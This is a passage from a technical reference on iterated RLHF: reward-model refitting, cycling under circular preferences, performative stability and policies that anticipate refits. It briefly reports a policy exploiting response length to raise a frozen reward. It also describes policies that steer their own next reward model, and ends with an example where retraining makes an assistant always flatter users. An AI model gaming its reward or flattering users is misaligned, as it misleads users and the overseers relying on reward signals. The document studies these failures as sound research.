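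Other researchers refit the reward model during training without comparing successive versions. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the reward model learns to distinguish the policy's responses from demonstrations. When the reward model was frozen, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could increase its reward by exploiting response length, and refitting suppressed this shortcut. Refitting also improved quality, but only with some choices of features for the reward model.

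*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes refitting a reward model at fixed intervals, such as every few hundred steps, to an expert model's grades of the latest policy's answers. The results generally didn't depend much on the interval, within reason. That is encouraging for developers who can't refit often, but two schedules could produce equally good policies from quite different reward models. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) compares updated reward models with the original on six benchmarks, which again measures accuracy, not the distance between refits.

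More frequent updates don't guarantee stability. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after training on some number of batches. The previous remedies they tested prevented this but performed worse than their own method.

### Predicting the next batch

Meta's loop provides the closest thing to a published measurement of the distance between successive reward models. Nie and colleagues tested four of them on each batch of human comparisons. The four were trained on data up to September, October, November and December 2024. Annotators judged replies in existing conversations for the static batches and chatted with the character themselves for the interactive ones.

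The table gives the accuracy of the previous reward model on each new batch, followed by the accuracy of the model refitted with that batch.

| New batch | Static, before refit | Static, after refit | Interactive, before refit | Interactive, after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

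Nie and colleagues summarize the old reward models' accuracy on later batches as about 55–60% for static data and 50–55% for interactive data, although the static figure for December is slightly higher. Guessing would give 50%, so the old models were little better than chance on new interactive data.

If the loop had settled, the old and new reward models would rank pairs the same way, apart from random variation. Two models whose accuracies differ by 12 points must disagree on at least 12% of the pairs. Successive reward models therefore disagreed on at least 12% to 17% of the pairs in each new static batch and 12% to 14% in each new interactive batch. These minimums did not clearly fall over the three refits. Some of the disagreement could come from memorization if the test pairs were also in the training data.

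The disagreement had other causes besides new responses. Meta added image generation after the launch, and the prompts came from what users were writing at the time. The prompts also depended partly on the policy, because each one included the character's earlier replies in the conversation. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the reward model from changes in the product and its users. To isolate the reward model's effect, the team could have had the same annotators judge old and new policies' answers to the same prompts.

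The December model was 74.2% accurate on the September static batch, compared with 72.5% for the September model. Nie and colleagues found no conflict between batches, which they attribute to their consistent annotation guidelines. These results suggest that the responses changed more than the annotators' standards did, which would make convergence easier. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a reward model with 70 billion parameters might recognize the style of each period and learn a separate standard for it.

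### Why shrinking gains are weak evidence of a stable point

Quality can stay constant while the policy cycles, so a team that records only quality could wrongly conclude that the loop has settled. In the earlier one-parameter example, a response y has utility y − y²/2, which peaks at y = 1. A policy that alternates between average responses of 0.5 and 1.5 has the same average utility in every round.

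Gains can also shrink just before a loop starts to move away from a stable point. Near such a point, errors in different directions can grow or shrink at different rates. In an example calculated for this reference, one error starts at 1 and halves every round, while another starts at 0.02 and grows by half every round. Their sum falls from 1.02 to 0.53, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.16 over four rounds, then rises and exceeds its starting value by the tenth. Shi and colleagues' results worsened in the fourth iteration after three rounds of improvement. That may have a different cause, but it shows that three improving rounds don't rule out a reversal.

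Keeping all the old data makes changes shrink even when no stable point exists. In an earlier example, the best refit to the data from φ is 1 + φ, so refitting to only the newest data gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If each refit instead uses every batch so far in equal shares, the results are 1, 1.5, 1.83, 2.08 and so on. Refit number t adds 1/t, so the fifteenth refit changes the parameter by only 0.07. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and so does the parameter. Small changes are therefore especially weak evidence of convergence under this method, which gave Wolf and colleagues their best results.

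Most published loops are short, partly because they take a lot of resources to run. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on a single GPU to run four rounds with one seed, and another 18 to score the results, even though their models were small and no human labelled anything. Using simulated judges takes fewer resources, but it also removes a possible source of instability, because their standards don't shift. Meta's loop used human annotators, but its developers also changed the product and corrected the training data between versions.

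A direct test of convergence would need little extra training. A team could save every reward model, score the same set of response pairs with each one, and calculate the typical difference in margins between successive models. The set should include pairs from the newest policy, since successive models might differ only in how they score new responses. Refitting twice to the same data with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is noise. If the differences fell to that level and stayed there for many rounds, that would be much better evidence of convergence than a plateau in quality. Running the loop again from a different initial reward model would test whether it always converges to the same result.

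## What makes refitting cycle, and which changes to the procedure prevent it?

A loop cycles when each refit overcorrects for the one before. The earlier one-parameter reward model overcorrected because it lacked a feature. More capacity doesn't help if judges' preferences are circular, as when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows when such preferences prevent convergence and which settings allow it.

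### Preferences that run in a circle

Chen and colleagues mainly study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains a policy directly on preference judgments, without a reward model. In effect, IPO rewards each response with its win rate, the average chance that a judge prefers it to a response from the training data. For one prompt with a finite list of responses, a round of their loop is

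π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(win_t(y)/τ).

The KL coefficient τ is 1 divided by the paper's "inverse temperature". The exponent α sets how closely the reference policy follows the trained one. At α = 0 the reference stays fixed, and at α = 1 it is always the previous round's policy. The win rates also depend on the on-policy share s, which is the fraction of compared responses that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source.

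Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 75% of the time. The reference is fixed and uniform, all comparisons are on-policy, and τ = 0.1. If the policy starts with slightly too much of A, its output develops as follows:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| 2 | 21% | 40% | 38% |
| 3 | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| 4 | 59% | 21% | 20% |

The response that beats the current leader replaces it, and after four rounds A leads again, by a wider margin than at the start.

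For preferences of 50% plus a, Chen and colleagues prove that the even split is unstable if

α² + a²s²/(3τ²) > 1.

Near the even split, each round rotates a small deviation and multiplies its size by the square root of the left side. If the reference is fixed, all the data is on-policy and a = 0.25, the loop moves away from the even split when τ is below 0.144.

Their convergence theorem covers any preferences. Let P be the table of chances that each response beats each other one, and let N be the spectral norm of P − ½, the most that this matrix can lengthen a vector. The loop converges to a single policy from any start if

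α + sN/(2τ) < 1.

α is what the reference carries over from the old policy. The other term is the product of three limits. The policy changes by at most ½ per unit of change in its log-probabilities, the win rates change by at most sN per unit of change in the policy, and the next log-probabilities change by at most 1/τ per unit of change in the win rates. In the example, N is 0.433, so the theorem guarantees convergence for τ above 0.217. Between 0.144 and 0.217, small deviations die out, but the theorem doesn't cover larger ones.

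Chen and colleagues say N measures the part of P that can cause cycling, but N can be large even when the preferences contain no circle. With two responses, one of which wins 75% of the time, N is 0.25. Their win rates differ by 0.25 under any policy, so with a fixed reference the loop settles after one round at any τ. N also grows with the number of responses. For 1,000 strictly ranked responses, where the better one always wins, N is about 318. With a fixed reference and only on-policy data, the theorem then requires τ to be above about 159.

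### When the reference follows the policy

A different failure occurs when judges have a consistent ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference is always the previous policy (α = 1), the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top-ranked response, which they call entropy collapse. Their proof assumes strong transitivity, meaning that a response beats those further down the ranking at least as often as those just below it.

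Each round adds the current advantage to all the earlier ones. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, τ = 1, and the policy starts by producing each equally often. With a fixed reference, the policy produces A 56% of the time and stays there. With α = 1, it produces A 99% of the time after 20 rounds and continues toward 100%. With α = 0.9, it approaches 91%.

As in the middle case, a loop with a moving reference always has the same stable policies as one with a fixed reference and the smaller KL coefficient τ(1 − α). This follows from setting π_{t+1} equal to π_t in the map. At α = 0.9, the penalty is therefore only a tenth as strong in the long run as it would be with a fixed reference and the same τ.

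In the example with two responses, the on-policy share s makes no difference to how far the policy concentrates. The published bound on that concentration grows with s/τ, which suggests that using less on-policy data would limit the collapse. However, the factor s appears to come from a lemma that multiplies the win rates by s, which the map does not do.

Chen and colleagues also ran the map on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several attributes. For each pair among four responses, they picked an attribute at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference. This gave 118 circular preference tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Over 3,000 rounds, a larger α or s/τ produced stronger oscillation on average in the circular tables and lower entropy in the strongly transitive ones. The "policy" in these runs was a list of four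 probabilities, not a language model. The circular preferences also arose partly from choosing attributes at random, so the number of circular tables doesn't show how often real judges have circular preferences.

### What carries over to a separate reward model

An appendix covers Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which also trains the policy directly but assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each round finds the scores that best fit the current comparisons and produces the policy π_ref · exp(score/τ), where, as before, the reference π_ref may change. This is the refit map G for a reward model that can score each response independently of the others.

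With a fixed reference and only on-policy data, the DPO version of the circular example therefore also cycles when τ is below 0.58, the same threshold that the slope of the refit map gave earlier. This is four times the IPO threshold because Bradley–Terry scores change four times as much as win rates near even odds, where a 0.01 difference in probability corresponds to a 0.04 difference in score.

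Chen and colleagues also prove a converse to the earlier result that an exact reward model settles after one round. If preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best scores always depend on how the comparisons are sampled. When nearly all comparisons involve the same two responses, the scores must match the judges on that pair. Scores that stayed the same under every sampling scheme would therefore have to match the judges on every pair, which would mean the preferences fit the model.

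The convergence guarantee becomes much weaker. Let μ be (1 − s) times the smallest probability in the fixed source, and let B be the largest difference between any two fitted scores. The condition is

α + s/(τμ²σ′(B)) < 1.

In the circular example with half the data on-policy, this requires τ above 90, although small deviations already die out when τ is above 0.29. The theorem never applies to a loop that refits only to the newest policy's responses, because μ is then zero.

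IPO and reward models also differ in how the policy collapses. Under IPO, sampling more of the best responses widens the gaps between them, because good responses all beat a bad one nearly every time and their win rates differ only against strong competition. If a reward model fits the judges exactly, its scores don't depend on the sampling, so the gaps stay the same. But the policy still collapses if the reference follows it completely, because each round adds the same scores again, even though the reward model itself is stable.

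Chen and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover responses that share parameters. In a real reward network, adjusting one score changes others, so refitting may cycle even when judges rank all responses consistently, as it did in the one-parameter model.

### Five changes to the same loop

That one-parameter model is a convenient test, because its refits move away from the stable point at τ = 0.4, where the refit map has a slope of −2.07. The table gives the smallest change of each kind that makes refits settle from a nearby start. The judges' utility peaks at a response of 1. (These calculations are this reference's own.)

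| Change | Needed to settle | Average response at the stable point |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does not settle | 0.62 |
| Stronger KL penalty | τ above 1.12 | 0.40 |
| L2 penalty | λ above 1.46 | 0.45 |
| Responses from the reference policy in every batch | More than 84% | 1.42 |
| Training on recent rounds in equal shares | Three rounds | 0.62 |
| Partial updates | Less than 65% of each new fit | 0.62 |

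The KL penalty, the L2 penalty and the fixed data move the stable point because they change either the data or the loss at that point. Partial updates and training on recent rounds don't move it, because once the reward model stops changing, averaging the old model with an identical new one has no effect, and all recent batches have the same distribution.

### Stronger penalties

Raising τ is the most general fix because it weakens the loop whether refits overshoot or drift in one direction. But it also keeps the policy closer to the reference, so the average response at the stable point falls from 0.62 to 0.40 or less.

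An L2 penalty with weight λ adds curvature that doesn't depend on the data, so the factor in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem changes from εβ/γ to εβ/(γ + λ), where β limits how much the gradient changes with the data. Any λ above εβ − γ is enough to prevent cycling. In the one-parameter example, where the loss is half the squared error, the required λ of 1.46 is larger than the curvature of 1.20 that the data supply at the new stable point, so the penalty largely determines the fitted weight.

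### A fixed share of outside data

If only a share s of each batch comes from the current policy, only that share changes with the reward model. The sensitivity falls from ε to sε, and refitting converges if s is below γ/(εβ). The rest of the batch could be responses written by people, or responses from a frozen model, with people judging the responses again each round.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) prove in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that two generative models training on real data, their own outputs and each other's both converge to a unique stable point if the share of real data is large enough in every round. The proof requires strongly convex, smooth losses. Interaction between the models makes the convergence condition stricter. For two models with identical constants, the accompanying theorem requires εβ/γ to be below 1/4 instead of 1.

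Wei and colleagues' guarantee for shifting tastes requires even more outside data. It applies only when over five sixths of the training data come from the fixed source, even if users choose almost at random. They also tested the effect of outside data on an image generator trained on ten classes of pictures, with simulated users whose choices were much less random. When the training data contained only the users' picks and the users initially liked airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. With 90% real pictures in each batch, each class stayed near 10% of the output, whether users initially liked airplanes or cats.

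The theorem would have allowed less than one pick in ten billion training examples in that experiment, so its guarantee is extremely conservative. The runs don't fully confirm that the loop's final result is independent of its starting point, because the simulated tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round and still mostly reflected their initial values after 20 rounds.

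For a reward model, outside data also cover responses that the policy has stopped writing. In the earlier language example with an L2 penalty, the weight on English alternated between 1.84 and about 0 because every second batch contained no mixed pairs. If a tenth of every batch comes from the reference policy, about 5% of the pairs in every batch are mixed, and the weight goes from 1.84 to 0.92 and stays there. A small share is enough here because missing comparisons caused the cycle. In the one-parameter example, the cause is a missing feature, and more than 84% of the data has to come from outside.

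### Training on past rounds

Khorsandi and colleagues refit to an equal mixture of the two latest datasets. They prove that this multiplies the contraction factor √ε · M/γ, which is defined by comparing models' predictions, by √3/2 (about 87%). The guarantee then covers loops whose original factor is below 1.155 instead of 1, provided that the induced distributions stay close to the base distribution. The gain is small for RLHF, where the earlier estimate of 168 at τ = 0.05 would fall only to about 145, still far above 1.

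They also prove that other ways of weighting past datasets can't help much in the worst case. For the parameter-based theorem, there is a problem on which every weighting leaves at least a fraction of about εβ/(2γ) of the distance after each round. For the prediction-based theorem, the limit is about 0.42 times the original factor. Each limit comes from one hard problem, so a particular loop may gain more.

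Mixing in data from earlier rounds helps more when refitting overshoots. Near a stable point of a one-parameter model, training on equal shares of the last n datasets makes refitting converge whenever the slope is between −n and 1. For the slope of −2.07, two rounds of data are therefore slightly too few, but three are enough.

Refitting to the data from every round, the method that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, converges for any slope below 1 but can be very slow. At a slope of 0.9, refitting to only the newest data halves the distance to the fixed point in seven rounds, while refitting to the full history takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the loop has already run. If the slope is above 1, errors grow without changing direction, and no mixture of old and new data prevents this.

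In a credit-scoring simulation, Khorsandi and colleagues measured how much a model's loss changed when deploying the model changed the data. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change, particularly in the early rounds, but adding more datasets helped less and less. Training time and memory grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

### Partial updates

Instead of replacing the old reward model, a team can move only part of the way to the new fit:

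φ_{t+1} = (1 − h)φ_t + h · G(φ_t).

If G has slope g at the stable point, this procedure has slope 1 − h(1 − g). For g = −2.07 it is 1 − 3.07h, which lies between −1 and 1 when h is below 0.65. Starting from a weight of 1, with a stable value of 0.246, the results are:

| Round | h = 1 | h = 0.8 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.59 | −0.28 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 1.39 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
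| 3 | −1.93 | −0.53 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The limit of 0.65 on h applies near the stable point. The refit map is steeper elsewhere, with slopes down to −3.75, so convergence from every starting weight is certain only for h below 0.42.

With many parameters, refitting that starts near a stable point converges to it for a small enough step size h if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian J has a real part below 1. Rotations need especially small steps. In the circular example with a separate reward model and τ = 0.1, h must be below about 0.06.

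Using a moving reference policy is equivalent to making a partial update. The map of Chen and colleagues takes a weighted average, with weight α on the old log-probabilities and 1 − α on those that a fixed-reference loop with coefficient τ(1 − α) would produce. The circular IPO example cycles with a fixed reference and τ = 0.1 but settles with a moving reference, α = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, although both versions have the same stable policy. Chen and colleagues' advice to keep α small is right when τ stays the same, but raising τ along with α can make the loop more stable.

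Another version penalizes the new model's distance from the previous one with (λ/2)‖φ − φ_t‖². For a loss with the same curvature γ in every direction, this is exactly a partial update with h = γ/(γ + λ). Khorsandi and colleagues show that it has the same worst-case lower bound as mixtures of past data, and their convergence rates for it are no better than for ordinary refitting. This is because smaller steps only slow down a loop that approaches its stable point from one side. With h = 0.5, for example, a slope of 0.9 rises to 0.95. If the slope is above 1, partial updates can't bring it below 1.

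Averaging parameters makes sense for a linear head but can fail for deep networks, because averaging two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units can produce a reward model quite different from either. Averaging the scores avoids this problem but requires running more than one network.

### Measuring the rate of contraction

In the direct test described earlier, a team compares successive reward models on a fixed probe set and measures the noise by refitting to the same data with new seeds. If the probe set has several responses to each prompt, from early and recent policies, the team can also use these scores to estimate how quickly successive refits are approaching each other.

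1. For each prompt, subtract each reward model's average score, which doesn't affect the policy.
2. Calculate d_t, the root mean square difference between the scores of reward models t and t − 1.
3. Calculate n, the typical distance between refits to the same data, in the same way.
4. Compare the latest distance with the one before it, after removing the noise: √(d_{t+1}² − n²) / √(d_t² − n²).

The scores should keep their original spread, because doubling them all has the same effect on the policy as halving τ. If the team uses partial updates, it should compare each full refit with the model that produced its data, because a small h would otherwise make every change look small.

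Removing the noise matters most near the end. Suppose the real changes are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise n is 0.3. The measured distances are then about 0.85, 0.50, 0.36 and 0.32, so the uncorrected ratio of successive distances rises from 0.59 to 0.88 while the real ratio stays at 0.5. The correction assumes that the noise in one refit is independent of the noise in the next. This is only roughly true, because noise also changes the policy and therefore the next batch. Once d_t is about as small as n, the ratio is uninformative.

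A ratio that stays well below 1 over many rounds is evidence that this run is settling, as far as the probe set can detect. It doesn't establish that G is a contraction, which would require it to bring any two reward models closer together. Another run could have a different limit, and larger, shrinking errors could still hide a slowly growing one. The margin below 1 matters because in the earlier example where each refit uses all past data and adds 1/t to the parameter, the ratio is always below 1 but the parameter grows without bound.

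A ratio above 1 in a single round doesn't prove divergence, because some loops move away briefly before they converge. A ratio near 1 with distances far above the noise suggests a cycle or a steady drift. Comparing models several rounds apart can distinguish a cycle from a drift. If the reward model alternates between two settings, successive versions stay far apart, but every second version is the same except for noise.

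Even clear convergence is not evidence that people agree with the scores. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop that uses no outside judgments and rewards each response with the log-probability the current policy gives it. The paper proves that repeated rounds shrink a measure of the policy's uncertainty. With τ = 1 and the previous policy as the reference, a policy that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time writes A 69% of the time after one exact round and 84% after two. With more rounds it converges to always writing A, even if every judge would have chosen B.

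## If refitting converges, is the resulting reward model any good?

A reward model that refitting no longer changes may still be bad. It might predict judges' verdicts poorly even on the responses its own policy writes. Another reward model might have a lower error on the responses that its policy would write. The policy might also serve people badly even if the predictions are accurate. Stability is relevant only to the first problem, and even there it guarantees only that no other setting of the same network's parameters fits the current responses better.

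### The best available fit can be poor

The earlier example of circular preferences shows how weak that guarantee is. At the stable point, the reward model predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is off by 25 percentage points, but no other scores would fit those responses better.

The outcome is much better if the reward model matches the judges on every response that the reference policy can write. The closed-form policy trained on that reward model is then the best one for the judges at that KL coefficient. Whether the policy also serves users depends on whether the judges want what users want.

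### How far is a stable point from the performative optimum?

Perdomo and colleagues limit the distance between any stable point φ_S and any performative optimum φ_O. Let L_z be the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Their Theorem 4.3 states that

‖φ_O − φ_S‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

To prove it, call this distance d and evaluate both models on the data that φ_S induces. Since φ_S fits those data best, strong convexity makes the loss of φ_O at least γd²/2 higher there. Evaluating φ_O on the data it induces instead lowers its loss by at most L_zεd. Because φ_O is the optimum, its loss on its own data can't exceed the loss of φ_S on its own data, so the reduction must be at least γd²/2. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, which gives the bound.

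The theorem doesn't require ε < γ/β, so it also applies to stable points that refitting never reaches. In the biased-coin example, with φ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083.

For a reward model, the bound is usually too loose to help. Take a linear head with 1,000 features and weights of length at most R, so that any two settings are at most 2R apart. The loss changes by at most R per unit of change in the feature difference. With the earlier values of 4/τ for ε and at most 0.001 for γ, the theorem's bound is at best 8,000R/τ. It therefore rules nothing out unless τ is above 4,000. (This calculation is this reference's own.)

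### A stable point with the highest possible loss

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that the gap between stability and optimality can be as large as the parameter range allows. In one dimension, their loss is −βφz + (γ/2)φ², and deploying φ makes every data point z equal to εφ. The best refit is (εβ/γ)φ, so refitting converges to 0 whenever ε is below γ/β. But a deployed model's loss on its own data is

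(γ/2 − εβ)φ².

If ε is above γ/(2β), the factor in parentheses is negative, and the loss is highest at 0. For ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, refitting therefore converges to the model with the highest loss.

For example, let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let φ lie between −10 and 10. Starting from 8, the refits are 6, 4.5, 3.4 and so on. Each refit lowers the loss on the data from the previous model, but the loss on the new model's own data rises from −16 to −9, −5.1 and −2.8, approaching 0. The lowest possible loss is −25, at either end of the range. Theorem 4.3 gives a bound of 15 here, but no allowed model is more than 10 away from 0.

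Miller and colleagues also give a condition that rules out this kind of failure. Any fixed model's loss on the data induced by an average of two deployed models must be no higher than the average of its losses on the data induced by each. If ε is also below γ/(2β), the performative loss is strongly convex. The stable point can still differ from the optimum, as it does for the coin, but an algorithm that accounts for the model's effect on the data can find the optimum by moving downhill on the performative loss.

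### Low error can come from easy comparisons

A team probably should not want the performative optimum of a reward model. In the coin example, the optimum has low error partly because it makes the coin more predictable. A reward model can similarly reduce its error by inducing responses that are easy to compare, even if some are bad.

Suppose a policy's answers are either clear or muddled, and the reference policy produces each kind half the time. Judges prefer a clear answer to a muddled one 90% of the time and split evenly between two answers of the same kind. The reward model scores clear answers w higher than muddled ones, so a fraction p = σ(w/τ) of the closed-form policy's answers are clear.

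Pairs of the same kind have a loss of log 2, or 0.693, whatever w is. Mixed pairs are easier to predict, with a loss of 0.325 if the reward model has the right lead, log 9. Their share is 2p(1 − p), which is largest when half the answers are muddled. The table compares the stable reward model with the one that has the lowest loss on its own data. (The example is this reference's own.)

| τ | Reward model | Predicted chance that clear beats muddled | Share of clear answers | Loss |
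|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable | 90% | 90% | 0.627 |
| 1 | Performative optimum | 75% | 75% | 0.582 |
| 0.1 | Stable | 90% | Over 99.99% | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | Performative optimum | 54% | 82% | 0.676 |

The stable reward model is exactly right and leads to a better policy than the performative optimum, but it has a higher loss. The performative optimum understates how much judges prefer clear answers, which keeps muddled answers in the data and makes more pairs predictable. At τ = 0.1, the stable model's loss equals that of a model that always predicts even odds, because almost every pair contains two equally good answers.

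A team that compares two reward models by measuring each one's loss on its own policy's responses could therefore choose the worse one. Scoring both models on the same pairs avoids this. Taking one response in each pair from the reference policy also removes the effect here, because half the pairs are then mixed regardless of what the trained policy writes.

### Perfect predictions with a poor policy

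A reward model can be stable, have the lowest possible error, and still lead to a poor policy. This happens in the linear loop from the convergence proof by Gauthier and colleagues, where the weights w grow along the line set by their starting values. Each response is a vector y with reward w·y, and a penalty of (τ/2)‖y‖² replaces the KL penalty, so the policy's best response is w/τ.

The same result, their Proposition D.10, shows that the loop ends beyond the best response on that line if utility is high enough that the weights are still growing when the policy reaches that response.

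In a two-dimensional example calculated for this reference, the utility is 10 · exp(−0.3 · d²), where d is the distance from the point (3, 1). The initial weights point along the first axis, τ is 0.2, and there is no weight decay. The best response on that axis is (3, 0), with a utility of 7.41, but the loop ends near (4.45, 0), where the utility is 3.95.

The predicted reward at that point is also 3.95, so the squared error is zero. No reward model can have a lower error on its own data, which makes this one a performative optimum as well as a stable point.

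The loop overshoots because the reward model learns how good the latest response is without learning which direction would improve it. At (3, 0), the model predicts a reward of 1.8 for a response whose true utility is 7.41. The next gradient steps raise the weights, which moves the policy further out. The weights keep growing until the true utility has fallen and the predicted reward has risen enough for the two to be equal.

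### A policy that anticipates the refit

Gauthier and colleagues attribute such failures to policy training that treats the reward model as fixed. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ\*(θ) the reward model refitted to that policy's responses. A policy that anticipated the refit would maximize F(θ) = J(θ, φ\*(θ)), where J is the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty. By the chain rule, the gradient of F has two parts:

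∇F = ∇_θ J + (dφ\*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_φ J.

The first is the standard policy gradient. The second, called the parameter-steering gradient, measures how a change in the policy alters the next reward model and thereby the policy's own reward. Standard iterated RLHF leaves out the second gradient.

They show that including this term is equivalent to ordinary policy training with a different reward:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − ḡᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(x, y).

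Here −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x, y) is the direction the fitted parameters would move if the response y became slightly more common. The vector ḡ is the average gradient of the score over the policy's responses, so its product with that direction is the resulting change in the average score.

The effect is easiest to see when the reward model fits a known utility U with squared error. The gradient ∇ℓ is then (r − U)∇r, and the added term is −(r − U) · ḡᵀH⁻¹∇r. If raising the score of y would also raise the average score, this term lowers the reward for y when the model overrates it (r > U) and raises the reward when the model underrates it (r < U). Gauthier and colleagues therefore call a foresighted policy self-correcting.

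This description isn't always accurate, because F contains the refitted model's score, which can differ from the true utility. But if the reward model includes an adjustable constant and is fitted by minimizing squared error without a regularization penalty, the best constant makes the average score equal the average utility on the policy's responses. F is then the average utility minus the KL penalty, even if the rest of the reward model is crude.

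The improvement comes from the true utility U, as an extreme case shows. If the reward model gives every response the same score, ordinary training learns nothing from it, and the corrected reward r̃ equals U exactly. But calculating r̃ requires the true utility of each response, and a developer who had that could train on it directly.

Pairwise comparisons don't determine the constant, so this argument doesn't extend to the Bradley–Terry loss. (The argument and the extreme case are this reference's own.)

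### Foresighted policy optimization and a simpler remedy

Gauthier and colleagues turn this analysis into a training method, foresighted policy optimization, which adds the steering term to the policy's objective with an adjustable weight κ. The cheaper version mentioned earlier replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and ḡ with the response's own gradient. For squared error, the correction becomes

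−κ(r − U)‖∇r‖².

In the overshooting example, this correction is zero at (4.45, 0) because r equals U there. It becomes positive as the response moves back along the axis or sideways toward the peak, so the policy would leave that point. In Gauthier and colleagues' own linear simulation, the corrected policy came close to the peak.

This version still requires U, or the judges' true preferences when the data are comparisons. To avoid that, Gauthier and colleagues use the latest change in the reward model as an estimate. A gradient step on one response changes its score by about −η(r − U)‖∇r‖², where η is the learning rate, and this is proportional to the correction. The policy can therefore train on

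r_t + κ(r_t − r_{t−1}),

which extrapolates the change between the last two reward models.

The estimated correction disappears when the reward model stops changing, so every stable point of the ordinary loop, including the one at (4.45, 0), is also a stable point of this version. The correction can still change the path the loop takes. This may help if a run ends before the reward model settles, or it may lead the loop to a different stable point.

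Extrapolation can also make convergence harder. In the earlier one-parameter example with τ = 2, ordinary refits overshoot but converge. If the policy trains on the extrapolated reward, they move away from the stable point once κ exceeds about 0.28. (These consequences are also this reference's own calculations.)

In Gauthier and colleagues' ablations, using a larger reward model or keeping all the old data largely prevented the failure without any correction, which suggests a simpler remedy. In the overshooting example, a reward model that matched the utility everywhere would likewise lead the policy to within about 0.1 of the peak, where the utility is 9.97.

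For most teams, increasing the reward model's capacity and retaining data seem the better first step, since neither requires the judges' preferences for every candidate answer. There is more reason to use foresight when the reward model can't be made accurate enough, but that is also when the correction is hardest to estimate without the true preferences.

### Which side moves first?

In a Stackelberg game, the result depends on which player leads. In the earlier credit simulation, the bank moves first and the applicants react. Perdomo and colleagues call this setting strategic classification and point out that the bank's best choice, allowing for that reaction, is the performative optimum. In RLHF, the corresponding leader is the reward model, which would be fitted to minimize its prediction error while allowing for the policy's reaction.

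Gauthier and colleagues reverse the order. Their policy leads by maximizing the reward it will receive after the refit, and the reward model follows by fitting the new responses. They note that Chakraborty and colleagues had earlier worked out a steering gradient for the case where the reward model leads.

The two leaders have different objectives, and neither objective is the quality of the answers. The table compares their optima in two examples. One is the choice between clear and muddled answers at τ = 1. The other is the one-parameter reward model at τ = 0.4, where utility peaks at a response of 1. (The figures are this reference's own. When the policy leads in the first example, the score of a muddled answer is fixed at 0.)

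| Solution | Share of clear answers | Average response, one-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 90% | 0.62 |
| Reward model leads | 75% | 0.69 |
| Policy leads | 90% | 0.33 |
| Best for the judges at the same KL coefficient | 90% | 0.71 |

Letting the reward model lead gives worse answers than the stable point in the first example and better ones in the second. Letting the policy lead makes no difference in the first example, because the refitted reward model is exact whatever responses the policy produces. In the second example, it does much worse than the stable point. The reward model in that example is a straight line through the origin, and the best-fitting line gets flatter as responses get larger. A policy that anticipates the refitting therefore stays closer to 0 to keep its predicted reward high. If the reward model also had an adjustable constant, the same policy would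 move to 0.71.

Ordinary refitting isn't guaranteed to reach either optimum, because neither side takes the other's reaction into account. At a stable point, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, the reward model can't reduce its loss while the data stay fixed, and the policy can't improve its objective while the reward model stays fixed. At a leader's optimum, a small change by the leader must have zero total effect on its objective, including the effect through the follower's reaction. The two conditions agree if that indirect effect is zero. This happens to the steering term when the reward model fits the judges exactly.

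The leader and follower can also be two language models. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), one policy writes a response, and a second policy sees it and tries to write one that judges prefer. This game has little bearing on the refitting loop because it has no scalar reward model to refit. But it offers a way to handle circular preferences, since the first policy can choose the response that is hardest to beat.

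### Stable policies that earn less than they could

Performative reinforcement learning studies policies that change the environment they act in. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) call a policy stable if it is the best response to the environment it creates. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable solution of a regularized problem if the regularization is strong enough relative to how much the environment reacts to the policy.

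Mandal and colleagues' example of a suboptimal stable policy has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, then a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ. Action b is better whenever θ is above zero, so the stable policy always chooses b and earns ½ per step. A policy that chooses a with probability ¼ earns ½ + ε/8. The difference is less than 1/32 because they require ε to be below ¼.

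A small change to the example, made for this reference, produces a much larger gap. Suppose an assistant can give candid or flattering answers, and candid ones build trust that raises users' ratings of everything it writes. If θ is the share of candid answers, a candid answer earns 0.8θ and a flattering one earns 0.1 + 0.8θ. Flattery always earns 0.1 more, so retraining leads to a policy that always flatters and earns 0.1, while a policy that was always candid would earn 0.8.

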